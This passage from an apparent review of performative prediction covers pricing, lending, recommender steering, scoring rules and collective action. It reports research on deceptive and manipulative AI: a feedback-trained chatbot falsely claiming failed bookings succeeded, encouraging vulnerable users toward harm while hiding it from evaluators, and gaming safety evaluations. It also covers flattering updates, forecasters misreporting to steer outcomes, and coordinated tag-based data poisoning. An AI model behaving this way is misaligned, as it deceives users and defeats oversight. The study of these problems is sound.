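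The paper also reports that both methods beat retraining when $\varepsilon$ was only 0.0001. It presents this as evidence that stable models are much worse than optimal ones, which seems doubtful. Applicants who shift their features by a ten-thousandth of the model's weights barely change the data, so the stable and optimal models should be almost the same. More likely, the retraining methods had not finished learning.

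### Robust methods and neural networks

A company that doesn't trust its estimate of the response can choose the model with the best worst case. Fybish and Susnjak describe a version of this for performative optimality that allows the true distribution map to differ from the assumed one.

Suppose the pricing firm knows only that $\varepsilon$ is between 0.5 and 1.5. If it assumes 0.5 and charges 5, its risk is −25 if it is right, but 0 if the true value is 1.5. If it charges 2.5, its risk is −18.75 or −12.5, respectively. The lower price gives up a quarter of the gain if the reaction is weak, but avoids gaining nothing if it is strong. Whether to accept this trade-off depends on how likely the firm thinks a strong reaction is, which a worst-case method ignores.

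Other robust methods are designed for stability. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) describes retraining against the worst distribution in a neighbourhood of the observed one, where the size of the neighbourhood depends on the deployed model. It proves that this retraining converges, and separately analyses how far the result is from optimal. Protecting against errors in the observed data doesn't by itself lead a company to a better model elsewhere.

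With neural networks, the distance between two models' parameters is a poor guide to how differently people will react, because networks with very different parameters can make identical predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a proposal by Mofakhami and colleagues to measure sensitivity by changes in the predictions rather than in the parameters. Retraining can then converge even if the loss isn't convex in the network's parameters, but only to a stable model. Lin and Zrnic suggest instead using a neural network to model people's response, since it could fit sudden drops and other odd shapes, but they leave that to future work.

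### What a pilot can guarantee

Rodemann and colleagues found in their study of job centres that a pilot guarantees less about a model's wider performance when more people react to the model. Their calculation assumes a limit on how strongly people react, but not that they react in a particular way.

They illustrate this with 60,147 German residents who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them (3%). They treat these changes as reactions to a model's predictions and calculate, with 95% confidence, that a refitted model's error on the original population exceeds its error on the sample by at most 0.3. The 3% who changed account for 0.29 of this limit, and the limited size of the sample accounts for 0.01. Forecasting a 50% risk for everyone gives an error of 0.69 on the same scale, so 0.3 is a weak guarantee. If reactions are strong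 enough, the limit also grows exponentially with the number of times the job centre retrains on its changed sample.

In a second exercise, they simulated job centres that sent between 1% and 50% of 41,585 job seekers on training, and assumed that everyone who was sent found work. They describe the weakening of the guarantee as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

The trade-off concerns what the job centre can prove about its model, which may differ from how well the model does, because the guarantees also cover cases where the pilot group and the wider population react in opposite ways. A centre with a good model of how training affects employment could learn more by sending more people on courses, especially if it chose some of those people at random. Lin and Zrnic's procedure relies on this kind of deliberate variation.

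The same caution applies to their practical advice to keep the first fitted model and use later samples only to estimate how many people react. The first model has the tightest guarantee, but it can have a much higher loss than a retrained one. A pricing firm that starts from demand for a free product sets its first price at 10, where the risk is 0, and retraining lowers the risk to −22.2.

### Deployments, delays and harm

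In practice, the methods differ most in how many models a company has to try on real people. Twenty rounds of trial changes, with two models per round, take 40 deployments. A navigation service might manage that in 40 days. A lender that has to wait two years to see who defaults would need 80 years if it tried the models one after another. The lender could test them in different regions at the same time, but only if the regions are similar and applicants in one don't respond to the rules in another.

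Some reactions are quicker to measure. The lender can see within months whether applicants have changed their card balances, and if it is sure that these changes don't affect repayment, it can fit a response model without waiting for defaults. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that if the applicants may have become better risks, the lender can't easily tell whether they have until the loans have been repaid or defaulted on.

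Switching models also costs more than collecting another week of data on the current one, and Jagadeesan and colleagues admit that their measure of cost treats the two alike. They also worry about the people on whom a company tests bad models, and consider it a major advantage that their method can discard such models untested. This protection is incomplete, since the firm's last test in the pricing example was a price of 10, the worst one available. The researchers suggest adding limits on what a company may try, which would prevent some experiments and so leave some models in doubt.

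Using a response model can avoid many harmful experiments, but a wrong model can also cause harm. Lin and Zrnic warn that a coarse model may misrepresent some demographic groups. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a result about lenders who assume that all applicants game the rule perfectly. Among a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, this one leads to the "optimal" rule with the highest social burden.

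All the performance comparisons here used simulated reactions, so they show which method works best when people behave roughly as researchers imagine. A company can at least test its own response model by deploying the recommended model briefly and comparing the new data with the forecast. In the example with the rival, the fitted line predicts demand of about 6 at a price of 2.9, but the firm would see 3.6. It still wouldn't know the best price, but it would have reason to stop trusting the line.

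## Systems that gain by changing the people they predict

When the pricing firm cuts its price from 6.67 to 5, it gains by changing demand, and its customers have little reason to object. A recommendation system can also gain by changing what people like, and they may object to that much more.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the split between fitting current data and steering as a formula. Let $\phi$ be the deployed model, $\theta$ its replacement, and $R(\theta,\phi)$ the expected loss of $\theta$ on the data that $\phi$ produced. The performative risk of $\theta$ is then

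$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\underbrace{R(\theta,\phi)}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{R(\theta,\theta)-R(\theta,\phi)}_{\text{steering}}$$

Suppose visitors to a news site click on politics 60% of the time and on sport the rest. A new model predicts politics for everyone and puts political stories at the top of the page. On current data, it is wrong 40% of the time. If months of seeing this page shift the visitors' clicks to 90% politics, it will be wrong only 10% of the time. The learning term, which is the error on current data, is 0.40. The steering term, which is the change in error caused by the shift in clicks, is −0.30, although the model has no more information about any visitor than it did at the start.

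A site that predicts what its readers will click can also become more accurate by losing some of them. Suppose half the readers always click on politics and the other half choose at random between politics and one other topic. A model that always predicts politics is right 75% of the time. If the second half get bored and leave, the same model is always right. A count of clicks has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show whether the site found out what people wanted or changed what they wanted.

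Ordinary training on a fixed set of old records can't reward steering, because no choice of parameters alters the records. Retraining doesn't optimise for steering either, since each round takes the latest data as given, so any steering is a side effect. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways the incentive to steer could still arise. A model might search through possible predictions for the one with the highest expected score. Developers, or competition between companies, might select models by their results in use. Or a model trained only on historical data might behave differently once it can influence events.

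### An outer loop that rewards influence

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied selection by results. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the data. They call an incentive to cause this shift "hidden" if the learner would not act on it, however long it trained. They asked whether a routine change to the training method could make a learner act on such an incentive.

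Their first test asks a learner to predict two random numbers repeatedly. Both have a mean of zero, so the intended prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. This raises the expected squared error by at least 0.25 in the current round, but lowers it by 1 in the next if the first number would otherwise have had a variance of 1.

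In the second test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, and the designers set the learner to maximise only its reward in the current round. It should therefore always defect, earning −0.5 a round, even though always cooperating would earn 0.

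Ordinary learners almost never failed either test. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed, although the loss and the rewards were the same. A learner that happens to cooperate improves its own next round, so it scores higher than its rivals and the outer loop copies it.

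This can happen without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it was set to ignore future rewards. Because it mostly repeats its last move, it usually cooperates after cooperating (reward 0) and defects after defecting (reward −0.5), so it estimates a higher value for cooperating.

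As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that sacrifices its own score to improve the next round then benefits whichever rival arrives next. In both tests, this usually brought failures down to nearly the ordinary level, but with ten learners and a comparison after every step, cooperation still reached 20%.

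It did not work well in a more realistic simulation, which modelled a news recommender. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The outer loop selected for accuracy, which rose faster than without it. Users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Recommenders with an outer loop caused more drift than those without one only when accuracy was above 60%, and caused less drift below that.

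Because the researchers built the drift into the simulation, the result is evidence that the choice of training method can amplify an existing drift, not that real readers behave this way. A company that runs several recommenders for months and keeps the one with the best figures is arguably operating an outer loop too, even if nobody there thinks of it as training.

### Tastes and ratings

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated what happens when a company underestimates its effect on users. An algorithm recommends a number, the user says whether it should be higher or lower, and the algorithm adjusts. The user's stated taste is a weighted average of an original preference and everything recommended so far. After 100 rounds, the original preference still makes up a third of that taste in the company's test, but only about 5% for the actual user.

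They tried 100,000 settings for the size of the adjustments. Satisfaction in the company's test had a correlation of 0.8 with actual satisfaction. But the setting that did best in the test scored 61,099 points there and only 986 in reality, where the best available setting scored 56,539.

The size of that gap depends heavily on the scoring formula. A single recommendation within about 0.003 of the user's taste is worth at least 50,000 points, so one chance match can account for most of a total. The formula also measures satisfaction against the user's altered taste, so the low score isn't a penalty for changing the user. The simulation still shows that a test can badly misjudge an algorithm when it gets the feedback wrong, even if it ranks most options sensibly.

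A chatbot's reward can come directly from its users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure, and they tended to rate the chatbot badly if it admitted the error. After training, it told them that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, it learned to encourage simulated users who said they wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rewarded encouragement.

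The most worrying result came when only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them, so an evaluator who tested the chatbot with an average user would have seen nothing wrong. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety evaluations. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

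These users were language models playing a part, and the researchers had asked for backgrounds suggesting that the vulnerable ones were gullible or over-dependent. It may be harder to tell which real people are vulnerable. Much of the behaviour also isn't steering in the strict sense. The therapy conversations lasted a single turn, so the chatbot learned what each user would reward but didn't change it. The clearest case of steering comes from a set-up that Williams and colleagues call unrealistic, in which users were unsure about, for example, trying a harmful drug. The chatbot learned to play down the risks, the users took the drug, and a pleasant experience raised their later ratings.

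In 2025, OpenAI added users' ratings to GPT-4o's training rewards and released an update that flattered users, which it then withdrew. The episode showed that a related problem could reach a mass product, although flattering everyone is cruder than singling out vulnerable users. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's later opinions on the subject they had written about. Lasting influence of this kind is therefore possible, but the experiment does not show that any company's training has produced a model that exploits it.

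### Paying for an accurate forecast

A single forecaster paid for accuracy faces the same temptation. Suppose the forecaster gives a probability $p$ for an event and receives $-(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the forecast can't affect the event, the forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability $q$. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

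An honest forecaster's average score is then $-q(1-q)$, which is −0.25 when the event has a 50% chance, −0.09 when it has a 10% or 90% chance, and 0 when it is certain to happen or certain not to. A forecaster that can influence events therefore has a reason to make them more certain.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

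$$R(p)=p-1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. The table adds the forecaster's average score under the rule above.

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | −0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.054 |

The rule gives the same score to an honest forecast that the bank is fairly safe and an honest forecast that it will probably collapse. A forecaster gets the highest score by falsely announcing that a run is certain, which is ruinous for the bank.

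A system can score better by misreporting even when only one forecast would match the actual chance of the event. Suppose that forecast is 60%, and each percentage point added to it raises the actual chance by a fifth of a point. The best-scoring forecast is then about 63%, which makes the actual chance about 61%. If each added point raises the actual chance by half a point, the best-scoring forecast is 100%, which makes the actual chance 80%.

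Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how people respond, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate. For yes-or-no events, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as desired, but only by rewarding accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. In their example, a human expert earns millions of dollars for precision near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the typical error was equivalent to moving about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

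Their alternative is to stop rewarding the forecaster for its effect on the world. If training repeatedly adjusts the forecast to fit the last observed outcome, and treats that outcome as fixed, it can settle only on a forecast that comes true. This is performative stability, which seemed second best for a firm that wanted the lowest possible loss but is the better aim for someone who wants honest forecasts. However, chance and the starting point then determine which of the bank's three futures the newspaper announces.

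### Making forecasters compete

Another approach is to forecast the outcome of each action people might take in response, as the hospital did when it forecast one risk with follow-up care and another without it. But the forecaster can still influence which action people choose. Hudson takes an example from Othman and Sandholm in which action A has a 50% chance of success and action B has 25%. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. If it reports both chances accurately, the user picks A and the average score is −0.69. If it falsely reports a 20% chance for A, the user picks B, whose result is easier to predict, and the average score rises to −0.56.

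Hudson proposes asking two or more forecasters and rewarding each with its own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose there are two, and the user believes the more favourable forecast for each action. If one forecaster understates A and the other is honest, the user still picks A, and the dishonest forecaster scores 0.22 less than the honest one. If both understate A, either could gain 0.22 by telling the truth. A forecaster no longer gains by leading the user to a more predictable action, because that makes prediction easier for both.

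Hudson also proves that no other kind of scoring rule can do this without building in the user's preferences between outcomes. In a small simulation designed to reward influence, models trained in the ordinary way made good predictions about the actions users chose and poor ones about the rest. Users ended up worse off with these models than with competing forecasters. Training with competition could also remove the manipulation from a model that had already learned it.

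The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, although the simulation worked when their predictions differed somewhat. The basic scheme also gives them no incentive to be accurate about options the user doesn't take. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, so a gloomy forecast about lunch can still affect which dish the professor orders.

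Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that the problem goes beyond choices between actions. If a forecast affects the outcome only through some intermediate variable, a forecast for each value of that variable has a definite right answer, but standard scoring rules still fail to reward it. One of their solutions scores a forecast by its estimated distance from the probabilities it caused. For a yes-or-no event, let $p$ be the forecast, $q$ the probability it caused, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ the outcomes of two independent cases, each 1 or 0. The product $(p-y_1)(p-y_2)$ then averages $(p-q)^2$, so a forecast that matches the probability it causes has an expected penalty of zero, however unpredictable the event. This would suit a forecast issued separately to many similar people, but not a newspaper's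 forecast about a single bank, because the newspaper can't observe the same bank twice.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had earlier used audits to design rules that discourage manipulation.

### How much a platform can steer

Everything so far depends on how much influence a forecaster has. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of it in *Performative Power* (2022). For a firm that has $n$ users and can take various actions $a$, such as changes to a ranking algorithm, it is

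$$P=\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[d(z_i,z_i^{a})\big]$$

Here $z_i$ is user $i$'s current data, $z_i^{a}$ is what it would be if the firm took action $a$, and $d$ is the distance between the two. Performative power $P$ is the average change in people's data under the most influential action available. Under suitable conditions, a firm can gain at most a constant times $P$ by steering. A firm with no performative power can only fit its predictions to people as they are. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a trader too small to affect prices. In a simple model they describe, competition between two firms with interchangeable services is enough to reduce performative power to zero.

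Since $P$ is defined by the most influential action, an experiment with any single action gives a lower bound on $P$. *Performative Power* uses a study of search advertising in which an advert got 0.0048 more clicks per showing in the first slot than in the second, an increase of 21% over the second slot's average.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment on search engines without the companies' cooperation. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results in the background, imitating changes to the search algorithm. Consistently ranking the first result lower diverted up to 66% of its clicks.

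They then sketched what this could mean for a shopping-comparison site that competes with Google's own. The sketch makes four assumptions:

- 80% of the site's search visitors come from Google.
- 70% of those visitors arrive when the site is among the top two results.
- Google can divert 20% fewer clicks from the second result than from the first, and the calculation uses this lower rate for both.
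- Google can't divert any clicks from lower positions.

The product, $0.8\times0.7\times0.8\times0.66\approx0.30$, suggests that Google could influence 30% of the site's traffic. The last two assumptions make the estimate cautious, but the first two matter more. If both of those shares were 50%, the estimate would be 13%. The 80% share is close to a 2012 figure of up to 82% from the European Commission's case against Google, which describes all incoming traffic to such sites. If the 80% share covers only search visitors, and half the site's visitors don't use a search engine, the 30% becomes 15%.

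The calculation also assumes that one person's clicks don't affect another's and that people keep using the search engine. These assumptions are reasonable over a few days, but less so over years of bad rankings. The experiment measured where people clicked, which may have little to do with whether Google can change what they want.

### Users who steer the platform

People can also influence the systems that predict them. A single applicant who games a lender's rule has to accept the rule as it is, but a group that coordinates its data can change what a platform's model learns.

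Suppose fans of little-known musicians add an unusual tag to songs on a streaming service and mark every tagged song as a favourite. The group supplies a fraction $\alpha$ of the training data, and the tag appears in a fraction $\xi$ of everyone else's. A theorem that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present says that the trained model will treat a newly tagged song as a favourite with probability at least

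$$S(\alpha)\geq1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi$$

If the tag is otherwise found on one song in 1,000, a group that supplies 1% of the data succeeds at least 90% of the time. About ten out of eleven tagged songs come from the group, so the tag does predict a favourite in the platform's data. A group that supplies only 0.1% of the data has practically no guarantee of success with this tag, but it would succeed 99.9% of the time with a tag otherwise found on one song in a million. Success depends on the group's size relative to how common the tag already is.

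If the model's approval raises a song's revenue by $\beta$, the group gains at least $S(\alpha)\beta$ per song. The members therefore gain most on platforms whose predictions have the strongest effects. But the theorem describes a platform that learns from whatever data it receives, and a real platform might detect the unusual tag and ignore it.

Groups can also interfere with each other. In experiments in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group's success rate could fall from nearly 100% when it acted alone to nearly 25% when a second group was active. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) derive bounds on success that each group can compute with only partial knowledge of the others' sizes and plans.

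### When influence is the purpose

A system's influence on the people it predicts is sometimes desirable. Wisconsin's dropout warnings were meant to change who graduated, and would have been useless if they had changed no outcomes. Krueger and colleagues make the same point about a system that alerts drivers to imminent collisions, since most of the crashes it predicts will not happen if it works.

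Fybish and Susnjak describe two opposing views set out by the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. On the appraisal view, a model's influence on people can be a benefit, and people should judge a model partly by its effects. On the mitigation view, modellers should anticipate people's reactions and correct for them. Khosrowi finds neither view satisfactory. The first could let modellers' values shape a forecast so much that nobody has reason to believe it, and the second could lose the good that a forecast might do.

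One test of such a change is whether anyone would want it if it didn't improve the system's accuracy score. A school would want a struggling pupil to graduate even though this makes its warning about the pupil look wrong. It is hard to think of a reader who would want narrower interests so that a news site could predict their clicks more accurately. A rise or fall in the score doesn't show whether the change is good, because a forecast that a nervous pupil will pass may help them to pass, which also makes the forecast correct.

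Wei and colleagues offer an algorithm for choosing training data so that a generative model and its users' tastes keep a desired amount of variety. This deliberately steers users. Even though many people would support the purpose, somebody still has to decide what counts as desirable, and users can't object to a choice they don't know about. A service could tell them what it is trying to change and measure that change separately from its accuracy.

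Removing a system's incentive to influence people is also different from rewarding it for keeping them the same. Krueger and colleagues generally prefer removing the incentive, since people's preferences should be free to change in response to good arguments or new evidence. A news recommender rewarded for keeping its readers' interests fixed would have an incentive to hide an article that might change their minds.
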